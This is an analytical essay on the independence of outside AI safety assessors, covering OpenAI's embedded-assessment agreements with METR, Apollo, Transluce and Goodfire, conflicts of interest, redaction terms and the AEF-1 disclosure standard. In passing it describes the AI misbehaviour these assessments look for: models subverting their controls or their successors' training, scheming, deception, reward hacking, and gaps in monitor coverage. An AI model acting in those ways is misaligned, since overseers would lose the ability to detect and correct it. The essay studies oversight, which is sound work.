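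Businesses could use Promptfoo to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many other suppliers. After OpenAI's purchase, a bank comparing those models would be using a tool owned by one of the suppliers. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's security tests into Frontier, its platform for businesses that create AI agents, and promised to continue the open-source project. TechInformed reported that Promptfoo would keep supporting a range of other companies' models, but that OpenAI had given no timetable for adding Promptfoo's features to Frontier.

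Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, an analysis for investors, predicts that businesses using several developers' models may switch to testing companies that no developer owns. It argues that Promptfoo's neutrality was part of what customers were buying. It offers no evidence that Promptfoo's tests now favour OpenAI.

Promptfoo is open source, so outsiders could check whether its tests have changed in favor of OpenAI's models since the purchase. They could run a version from before the purchase and a current version on the same set of models. If OpenAI's models scored better relative to the others in the current version, outsiders could examine which tests had changed and whether there was a good technical reason. This would not reveal changes to the parts of the commercial product that OpenAI keeps private.

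Goodfire reportedly had a chance to sell as well. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* describes several conversations between Goodfire and OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was then trying to understand how its models had caused security breaches. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives a fuller account of the report in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Unnamed sources said a senior OpenAI executive had proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, or making some other commercial deal. That price was over four times Goodfire's valuation in February. Goodfire's managers decided the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

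The newsletter thezvi invited readers to draw their own conclusions about Goodfire's motives and said its new role at OpenAI looked a lot like contract work. OpenAI did bring in an assessor it had recently considered buying. But Goodfire's expertise could explain both decisions, and its refusal of $5 billion suggests there are limits to what it would do to please OpenAI.

The prospect of being acquired can influence an assessor even if no developer has made an offer. Venture investors usually make their money when a start-up goes public or another company buys it. The developers that an AI testing start-up assesses are among the companies most likely to pay a high price for it. Its founders, and any staff with shares, may therefore see a client as a potential buyer and avoid publishing findings that would damage the relationship.

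A potential acquisition can put much more money at stake than a contract. Suppose a developer might pay *B* for a vendor that would be worth *S* on its own, and a harsh report lowers the probability of a sale by *q*. The report then costs the vendor's owners an expected *q*(*B* − *S*). If *B* is $5 billion, *S* is $1.25 billion and *q* is one percentage point, the expected cost is $37.5 million, about 20 times the vendor's expected loss of $1.8 million in the earlier invented example.

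This pressure disappears if the owners believe the company is worth more on its own. Goodfire's managers reportedly believed that, so *B* − *S* was negative for them, and losing OpenAI as a potential acquirer would have cost them nothing. They could still care about OpenAI as a customer. Their plan to sell to several developers also gives them a reason to protect Goodfire's reputation with OpenAI's competitors.

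A developer might also pay more for a vendor that finds serious faults. OpenAI approached Goodfire when OpenAI had problems it couldn't explain, so Goodfire's ability to find faults probably made it more attractive. The prospect of a sale may therefore encourage a vendor to investigate thoroughly in private but say less in public. A nonprofit such as Transluce has no shareholders who could profit from a sale, although a developer can still hire its staff.

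### Staff and donors

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that nonprofit evaluators are also closely tied to AI companies. He examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that had called for developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He traces these ties through people who move between organisations and through donors with stakes in AI companies.

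One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed AI grants at Longview Philanthropy. Longview is part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with charitable money and has funded much of AI safety research. Another is Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

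Bak-Coleman says that billionaires invest in AI companies and also give money to charities that fund organisations assessing those companies. He asks whether people would trust a group overseeing Shell and BP if its money came from a charity funded by oil investors. He also borrows a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all of an evaluator's conflicts would trust its assessment materially less.

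He expects critics to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable funds and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their minds about the companies. He answers that he is concerned with the structure as a whole and how it looks to the public, whatever the individuals intend. In IESBA's terms, this is mainly an argument about independence in appearance. He used AI extensively to map the connections and asked readers to report errors, so anyone relying on a particular connection should check its source.

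The direction of any bias is harder to predict than the oil comparison suggests. An oil investor would usually want lenient oversight, but a donor with shares in one AI developer could gain from harsh findings about another. Many of these donors also give because they think AI is dangerous, so an evaluator that wants another grant might feel pressure to find danger. Not all former employees protect their old employers. Three safety researchers publicly criticised OpenAI's conditions for outside assessors shortly after the company fired them, as thezvi recounts.

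Another reply is that few people have the skills to assess frontier models, and many of them learned those skills at a developer. Only someone with access to such a model can practise studying how it was trained. According to Menlo, Goodfire's team includes Tom McGrath, who co-founded Google DeepMind's interpretability team; Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic; and Lee Sharkey, who co-founded Apollo Research, another of the four assessors working with OpenAI. An assessor that refused to hire anyone with such connections might be more independent but worse at finding problems.

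Recusals can quickly reduce the number of available experts. Christiano, for example, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later helped the US government evaluate frontier models. Now that he sits on the Foundation's board, he no longer helps the government evaluate any developer's models, including those of OpenAI's competitors.

The shortage of experts is a good reason to accept people who used to work for developers, but a weaker reason to let them keep shares in a company they assess or negotiate a job with it during the assessment. Bak-Coleman's second essay cites an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on an assessment of the company. There is no evidence that this affected the result, but the evaluator could have postponed the talks or left the project without giving up any expertise.

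## How contracts control what an assessor sees and publishes

An assessor that takes no fees from a developer and owns no shares in it can still depend on the developer for access to unreleased models. The developer also decides whether to work with the assessor again. Their contract usually specifies which models the assessor may examine, which employees it may question and what it may publish.

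### Why access matters to an unpaid assessor

Only OpenAI can offer access to its unreleased models, so a nonprofit that loses this access can't replace it the way it might replace a donor. In the earlier calculation of when leniency benefits an assessor, *V* was the value of a developer's contract. For an unpaid assessor, *V* is the value of the next invitation, which helps it do original research, recruit good staff and show donors that its work matters. If the assessor sells no monitoring, *g* is zero, so nothing offsets the loss of that invitation.

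Concern for safety can add to this pressure. An evaluator who believes that next year's model could be dangerous has a good reason to want to be inside the company while that model is being trained. Softening a sentence in this year's report might seem a small concession for that access, even to an evaluator who gains no money from it.

A developer's choice of whom to invite can distort the public record even when every assessor is honest. Suppose five careful teams estimate how often a model misbehaves and, because their methods differ, get 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, for an average of 6%. If the developer invites back only the three teams with the lowest estimates, and they test an equally risky model with the same methods as before, the average falls to 4%.

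Developers sometimes invite critics back. In a pilot in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood found faults in OpenAI's internal safeguards, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR that autumn. Redwood was not among the four assessors OpenAI chose, but it may not have wanted a place. A developer that dropped all its critics would also gain much less credibility from outside assessment.

A short visit can weaken an assessor's findings even if the assessor is not lenient. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI gave three outside researchers two days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, then invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. The researchers had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

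### From the September pledges to the November agreements

After the break-in, Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman responded with a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12, 2026, according to thezvi. OpenAI also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In a statement quoted by ITPro, it described these commitments as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls". This promise is much weaker than Altman's, because a company could keep it by showing an assessor a few controls and some documents.

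Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for them to follow. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, under one principle, developers should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay keeps attackers from learning about a flaw before it is fixed, but it also means the public first hears of a problem along with the news that the developer has fixed it.

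Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that assessors need access equivalent to an employee's. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model shortly before its public release, using the final checkpoint, the version saved at the end of training. Apollo argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do serious damage while only the developer's own staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, which testing the model alone cannot reveal.

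Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, reached a similar conclusion. It wrote in October that experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have.

While outside assessors were negotiating with OpenAI that autumn, the company fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face work. According to thezvi, they were ostensibly fired for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why the auditors had to, given Altman's pledge. All three later argued that OpenAI's conditions for assessors would make it easy for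 the company to hide things.

Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals and still have set terms that were too restrictive. As thezvi points out, the dismissals give other employees a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor, whatever the grounds were.

In early November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised fears that AI systems might soon build more powerful successors on their own, and some people in the field called for new regulation. METR published the report even though it depends on Anthropic's cooperation for future work of this kind.

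OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The four agreements differ in scope, and none gives the access that Altman had promised. Transluce says in its announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### What each assessor may examine

METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR can question versions of the model saved during the run and read transcripts and the records of OpenAI's monitors. It sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The two have provisionally agreed on a second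 assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on what it will cover.

Transluce is checking OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They may ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

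Apollo has the longest announced stay. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They are studying subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment, that of its successors, or the controls on either. OpenAI's version of the task is a list of four claims to assess:

- training did not encourage subversion
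- strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Claims of this kind are easier to disprove than to confirm. One clear case of subversion during internal use would refute the third claim, but confirming it would require Apollo to search the records of every model staff had used. Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If Apollo saw three months of records out of twelve and found nothing, it could vouch only for those three months.

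Apollo also knows OpenAI well, having published joint research with it on whether OpenAI's training against scheming works and on how models behave when they detect a test. This relationship gives Apollo a head start on the technical questions, but it is also a familiarity threat in IESBA's terms.

None of the four agreements has an assessor check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi notes. By Brundage and colleagues' definitions, the reviews done under these agreements are assessments but not audits. Transluce's planned follow-up would be closer to an audit because it would examine how test results influence OpenAI's decisions to release a model.

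That follow-up also shows how access can put pressure on an unpaid assessor. Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while it negotiates access for the second assessment. It could reduce the pressure by agreeing on the terms of the second assessment before OpenAI reads the first report.

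Even with wide access, an assessor must take some facts on trust. When METR judged in 2025 that further development of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk, it relied on its own tests, the model's reasoning and OpenAI's assertions. Those assertions covered, among other things, the model's expected abilities and the pressures it had faced in training. An embedded assessor could check some of them against training records, if the contract gave it access to the relevant ones.

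### Talking to employees

A developer's employees often know which records an assessor should ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She complained that only two of the four assessors seemed allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee therefore cannot raise a concern with Apollo without OpenAI being told.

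Apollo also can't publish something merely because an OpenAI employee said it. It must either establish the fact independently or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement, called an attestation. For example, if an engineer said that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in June, Apollo could report this after finding the gap in the monitor's logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

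The attestation rule protects readers from gossip and mistakes, since an engineer may misremember which monitor was off. It also gives OpenAI a say over facts supported only by an employee's word. How well the rule works will depend on how much Apollo can reveal about a refused attestation. If Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm one statement, readers won't know whether the statement concerned a serious problem.

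OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list. The list limits the risk that assessors will take secrets to competitors. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies worry about this, and Anthropic owns a small part of Goodfire, one of the four assessors. But OpenAI could limit the risk just as well by letting assessors pick names at random from everyone who worked on a training run.

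OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends, and may screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. A developer has more reason to object to an assessor's ties to competitors than to an assessor's friendships with the developer's staff, so the developer's screening cannot replace the assessor's own check.

### Redaction and the right to publish

OpenAI's earlier contracts gave it much more control over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, which required them to submit any publication for OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI says it reviewed their reports for accuracy as well as confidentiality. Several critical evaluators, including METR and Apollo, published reports under those terms.

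Under the excerpts, a tester's own results are OpenAI's confidential information, and "non-public models" include versions and snapshots that OpenAI has not released by the date of publication. If a tester found a flaw in an unreleased March snapshot and OpenAI released a corrected version in April, the tester would still need permission to describe the flaw. The public might then never learn how often outside testers received OpenAI models that had serious faults.

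Under the same excerpts, a tester may not use confidential information "commercially or otherwise" except to do its work for OpenAI. A vendor that also sells safety products would therefore not be allowed to train a bank's monitor on an attack it discovered in a private OpenAI test, unless OpenAI agreed or the attack was already public. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so some vendors may have negotiated different terms.

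The terms have changed since then, especially on what an assessor may say about the limits on its work.

| Agreement with OpenAI | OpenAI's control over the report | What the assessor may say about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Contract excerpts from 2025 | OpenAI must approve any publication in writing | The terms of the contract are themselves confidential |
| METR and Redwood, summer 2026 | The public gets only a broad summary, which OpenAI may redact | The assessors could not independently disclose the redactions |
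| Apollo, November 2026 | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, including evidence | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce, November 2026 | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Transluce can list the access it was refused and say whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. The publication term did not let them disclose OpenAI's redactions on their own, so readers of the summary could not tell whether it left out a trivial technical detail or an important finding. The two organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

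Apollo calls its right to describe such limits "meta-transparency". "We found no sign of subversion" is reassuring if Apollo saw every record it asked for, but much less so if OpenAI turned down half of its requests. Readers can tell which happened only if Apollo is free to list the refusals.

OpenAI has agreed not to redact a finding from Apollo's report simply because it is unfavourable. It has made a similar promise about withholding data, though it may still withhold data for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. These promises would be hard to enforce. A finding that a training method taught a model to deceive is unfavourable, but it also describes a confidential training method, so OpenAI could truthfully give confidentiality as its reason for removing it. Apollo could still tell readers that the redaction had weakened the evidence for its conclusion.

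Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it will examine at least one internal-only model and can't publish any results about it. This restriction may matter more than redaction. Apollo argued for embedded evaluators on the grounds that the most serious problems can arise in such models before release. The public would therefore learn nothing from this pilot about the models that Apollo considers most worrying, unless OpenAI released them.

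The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings and can act on them without waiting for publication. The committee's access could not make up for withholding findings from the public, because outsiders would not know what it had read or whether it had acted.

### Payment

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, and METR does not take money from AI companies. Apollo's general policy is to charge clients a market rate. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that no payment depended on the results.

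OpenAI's definition of compensation at that time included free or subsidised use of its models. By that definition, even Transluce receives some compensation, since OpenAI is covering its computing costs and providing devices and office space. This support is worth little to Transluce outside the assessment, so it creates a much weaker interest than a fee would. But it lets OpenAI influence how much testing Transluce can do.

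### Where assessment ends and contract work begins

Goodfire's agreement is closest to ordinary contract work. The company does monitoring and debugging mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make their models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

Suppose Goodfire discovers that an OpenAI model represents a user's request one way internally and describes it differently in its answer. Goodfire tells the company's researchers, who change the training, and the mismatch disappears. The model may well be safer, and Goodfire has done OpenAI a useful service. But a bank or a regulator would have no finding to rely on unless Goodfire also published how it measured the mismatch, what it could not examine and whether the problem returned in later versions.

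The other three agreements also help OpenAI improve its models. OpenAI said the summer pilot's findings had strengthened its safeguards, and Transluce plans to offer its insights to the company and the public. But METR, Apollo and Transluce each set out to test a claim or a safeguard, while Goodfire's main objective includes debugging and alignment.

OpenAI nevertheless announced all four together as "embedded assessments". Someone who saw only the headline might think that four independent bodies were checking OpenAI's safety, when one of them, Goodfire, was mostly there to help. OpenAI could have avoided this by announcing Goodfire's work separately as a research partnership.

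### The dispute over Apollo's access

Critics objected to the narrow scopes and approved contacts as soon as OpenAI announced the agreements. In response, OpenAI told NPR that the industry had no standard for embedded evaluations, and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learned. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

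The lack of a standard reasonably explains some early restrictions. A company that has never let outsiders read its training code may sensibly begin with a short trial, and OpenAI's terms already give assessors more freedom to describe their limits than the summer pilot did. But Altman's pledge did supply a standard, which OpenAI could apply by comparing each assessor's access with that of an employee doing similar research and publishing the differences and the reason for each.

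By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had publicly complained that OpenAI treated the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI planned to give at first. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said that the assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

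Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagree. Part of the disagreement may be about timing. The assessment has two stages, and Apollo plans one report on training and another on testing, internal use and detection. Records from one training run might be enough for the first report. They would not show what models did when OpenAI's staff used them, so Apollo could not write the second report without more access.

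The complaint is some evidence against the idea that dependence on access keeps assessors quiet, because Apollo criticised a developer it relied on for the rest of the pilot and for any later one. But it criticised the terms of its work, which is easier than publishing a damaging finding about a model, and it may have hoped public pressure would improve its bargaining position. Chen's displeasure also shows that speaking up can strain the relationship.

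Nightingale's researchers called the access "insufficient" in a memo and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would be useful if readers saw all of it. But a team that could not examine internal use could also truthfully say it found no evidence of subversion there, and a developer could quote only that statement in a system card.

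## What assessors are asked to disclose

A developer can quote one reassuring sentence from an assessment without mentioning who paid for the work, what it refused to show the assessor or what it removed from the report. AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, is the most developed attempt to give readers that information. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members include METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

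Evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, chairs the forum and heads governance at Transluce, and METR's staff contributed to it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). They know from experience which conditions matter, but they also have a reason to write conditions that their own organisations can already meet.

### What AEF-1 forbids and what it requires

Much of AEF-1 covers matters other than money. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, explains how it meets each of five parts: getting enough access and resources, minimising conflicts of interest, keeping control of the analysis, describing methods and results openly, and protecting sensitive information. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets open-ended queries to the model as the minimum access and access to its internal workings as the ideal. An evaluator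 who could only submit a fixed list of 200 questions would fall short of that minimum. Evaluators also need enough time and computing power to follow up what they find.

AEF-1 bans a few conflicts of interest and allows others if the evaluator discloses them. The table combines SecureBio's account with clauses quoted by Bak-Coleman, the standard's main critic.

| Subject | Forbidden | Allowed with disclosure |
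|---|---|---|
| Payment | Pay that depends on the findings | Other funding from the developer |
| Control | Organisational or financial control of the evaluator by the developer under test | A competitor's shares in the evaluator |
| Staff | | An evaluator who also works for the developer or a direct competitor |
| Redaction | Removing results because they are unfavourable | Removing sensitive information, with a note on whether this affects the conclusions |

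The term "financial control" is ambiguous. A developer that supplies 60% of a vendor's income has no legal power over it, but could ruin it by leaving. If control means ownership or formal authority, AEF-1 lets a dual-business vendor assess its largest customer as long as it discloses the relationship. The forum's September 2026 letter on embedded evaluators is stricter, because it rules out "other significant commercial business" with frontier companies. A vendor like Gray Swan could therefore probably satisfy AEF-1's payment rules and still be ineligible to work inside a developer under the letter.

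The evaluator fills in AEF-1's checklist itself and publishes it with the report. Readers mostly have to trust the answers, since few outsiders know who on a team owns shares or is looking for a job. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters of AEF-1, according to the AI Evaluator Forum.

SecureBio goes further than AEF-1 by publishing its own report alongside the developer's when the results are suitable for the public, so readers can see selectively quoted findings in context. It also publishes corrections. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and its public reports disclose which arrangement applied.

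### METR's disclosures about Anthropic

METR's November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work illustrates the checklist's uses and limits. After an 11-week assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

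The table gives METR's answers to the main questions a reader might have, including AEF-1's question about staff. It also has information that METR disclosed elsewhere.

| Question | METR's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Who paid? | Donors. METR took no payment from Anthropic |
| Did AI companies provide anything else of value? | Access to models, and tokens (units of model use), which METR also uses for its own research |
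| Did any evaluator also work for Anthropic or a direct competitor? | No, but one was in talks with Anthropic about a job |
| What could METR examine? | Data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff |
| What could Anthropic remove? | Any non-public information |
| What could METR reveal about the removals? | Whether Anthropic had made any, and whether the findings depended on them to a significant extent |

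The "No" about staff is accurate, since someone discussing a job does not yet have it, but a reader who saw only that answer would have missed the job discussions. METR seems to have made them public itself, since Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures in METR's report as his source.

The talks could have influenced the evaluator, but it is hard to say in which direction. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news that it was improving its models faster. But its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration could encourage regulators to step in. METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That criticism is some evidence that the evaluator was not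 lenient, although sympathy for Anthropic could still have affected a smaller judgement.

Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. If readers could examine that evidence, they could judge the conclusions without knowing anything about the evaluator. Because most of it was removed, it matters more whether the evaluator has a conflict of interest.

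Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. This is a serious argument, but outsiders cannot judge how much the details would help a competitor without seeing them.

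METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. In a German translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR assures readers that this table and other notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

METR has better terms for its separate work as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic, which Anthropic announced in mid-October, about three weeks before the report came out. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

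### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman criticised the forum's ties to AI companies in November 2026, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. He answered on December 3 with a list of what he considers its loopholes. More generally, he complains that AEF-1 ignores decades of research on conflicts of interest, despite having about 19 pages and 39 references. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many medical journals follow, covers the subject in about a page.

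The lengths differ partly because AEF-1 also covers access, methods and redaction. His complaint about the missing research is stronger. Medical journals have already faced several of the problems he identifies, and the forum could borrow their wording.

#### Past jobs and job offers

AEF-1's question about staff covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. An evaluator who left the developer a week earlier, recently finished consulting for it, or has an unsigned job offer from it can truthfully answer "No". By contrast, the journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within the 48 months before submission, and the ICMJE's disclosure form uses 36 months for most relationships.

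Besides the evaluator who was talking to Anthropic, Bak-Coleman gives two examples. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o and other models. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which assessed OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not list his earlier job. Bak-Coleman does not identify any finding that changed because of these ties.

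AEF-1 has a broader clause that could cover all three cases, requiring the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A job offer from the company under test is plainly relevant, and METR disclosed the talks with Anthropic even though the checklist has no question about them. But the May checklist left out Cunningham's recent job, so METR handled two similar ties differently. This can happen because the clause leaves each evaluator to decide what counts as relevant. A question about the past 48 months would have covered Cunningham's job without requiring that judgement.

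#### Control by a competitor

The ban on control applies to the "system provider", the company whose model the evaluator is testing. Bak-Coleman reads this clause as allowing OpenAI to control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. The evaluator would still have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it, just as Goodfire would have to disclose Anthropic's investment if Goodfire assessed OpenAI under AEF-1.

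He compares this with the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines for doctors. Under these rules, a panel member's tie to a company is relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one in the guideline. A member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

The text of AEF-1 supports this objection, and the forum has already partly addressed it. In its September letter, the forum asks that no frontier AI company own or govern an embedded evaluator, whether or not the evaluator is testing that company's models. The forum could add this condition to AEF-1, which also applies to other kinds of evaluation.

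#### Family and friends

AEF-1 mentions direct shareholdings of an evaluator's spouse, "spousal equivalent" or dependants. Bak-Coleman argues that it is too lenient about ties to other relatives, friends and colleagues. In his invented example, a man who co-founded an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and then evaluates the company. No specific question on the checklist would reveal her holding.

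The broader clause could also cover her shares, if the evaluator thought them relevant. METR has disclosed that some staff had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, so at least one adopter already takes a broad view of what to disclose. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that contracts between developers and evaluators could require disclosure of financial, professional and personal conflicts, as is required of financial auditors. The ICMJE also counts personal relationships and rivalries as possible sources of conflict.

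Assessors would find a question about friends harder to answer than one about shares. AI safety is a small field, and many researchers in the San Francisco area could list dozens of acquaintances at developers. Readers would learn little if every report listed them all. They would learn more if assessors were asked only whether they live with or are closely related to an employee of the developer, or have worked closely with the people who trained the model.

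#### Donors' holdings

A nonprofit can truthfully report that it takes no money from a developer even if much of its budget comes from someone who owns shares in that developer. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 does not require disclosure of those shares.

An evaluator may not know what its donors own, especially if the money passes through a foundation or a fund that pools gifts from many people. It could still ask its largest donors and report the answers, including any refusals. A rule limited to donors who provide more than, say, 10% of the budget would cover those with real influence without requiring the evaluator to check every small gift.

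#### Future access

Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from rewarding a favourable evaluator with another invitation. This is true, and better wording would not change it, because AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time and evaluators who fear exclusion are worried about the next one.

Adan and colleagues identify the same limit. They say AEF-1 starts from an evaluator who already has enough access to work with, and they ask who controls the resources needed for that work. In 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes, evaluators who designed tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. They class grants as under the evaluator's control for the period they cover, but credits from a technology company as only partly so, because the company can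 withdraw them. By that reasoning, METR's donations give it more freedom than its free tokens do.

SecureBio's work at Anthropic shows how a conflict of interest can arise even with a careful evaluator. Reuters reports that SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio had the lowest of three tiers of access, which requires evaluators to get Anthropic's approval before publishing. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. SecureBio therefore stood to gain from Anthropic's goodwill while judging Anthropic's work. There is no evidence that this affected its judgement, and Anthropic may just have wanted to start with a small project.

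As a partial remedy, the forum's September letter asks developers not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions and calls for funding that would continue after such conclusions. It acknowledges that its conditions are incomplete and that "far more work will be necessary". In the meantime, an evaluator can at least tell readers whether it was negotiating further access when it wrote its report.

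### Gray Swan's promises about independence

Gray Swan's promises about independence concern its public tests. It says that it funds the Frontier Hazard Tracker, controls the findings and publishes every result. It also says that it keeps models anonymous in Arena.

Each promise addresses a different way of distorting a finding. Paying for the tests prevents developers from buying a place in the ranking. Controlling the findings prevents developers from blocking a bad score, and publishing every result would prevent Gray Swan from dropping a score that embarrassed a customer. AEF-1's provisions on payment and analytic autonomy have similar aims.

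Readers cannot learn from these promises how much the ranked developers pay Gray Swan for other work. A developer could have no say in the tracker and still be a customer that Gray Swan would very much want to keep. The promises also do not cover the private evaluations that developers buy and cite in system cards.

Some of the tracker's notes could become useful disclosures with a little more detail. The unexplained credit to Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark hardly matters if Meta only reported a bug, but if it proposed scenarios, readers would want to know whether its own models had been trained on them. Readers could also judge the entry for the Cygnet version of Nvidia's model more easily if the note identified who modified the model and whether they had seen the test attacks.

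### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

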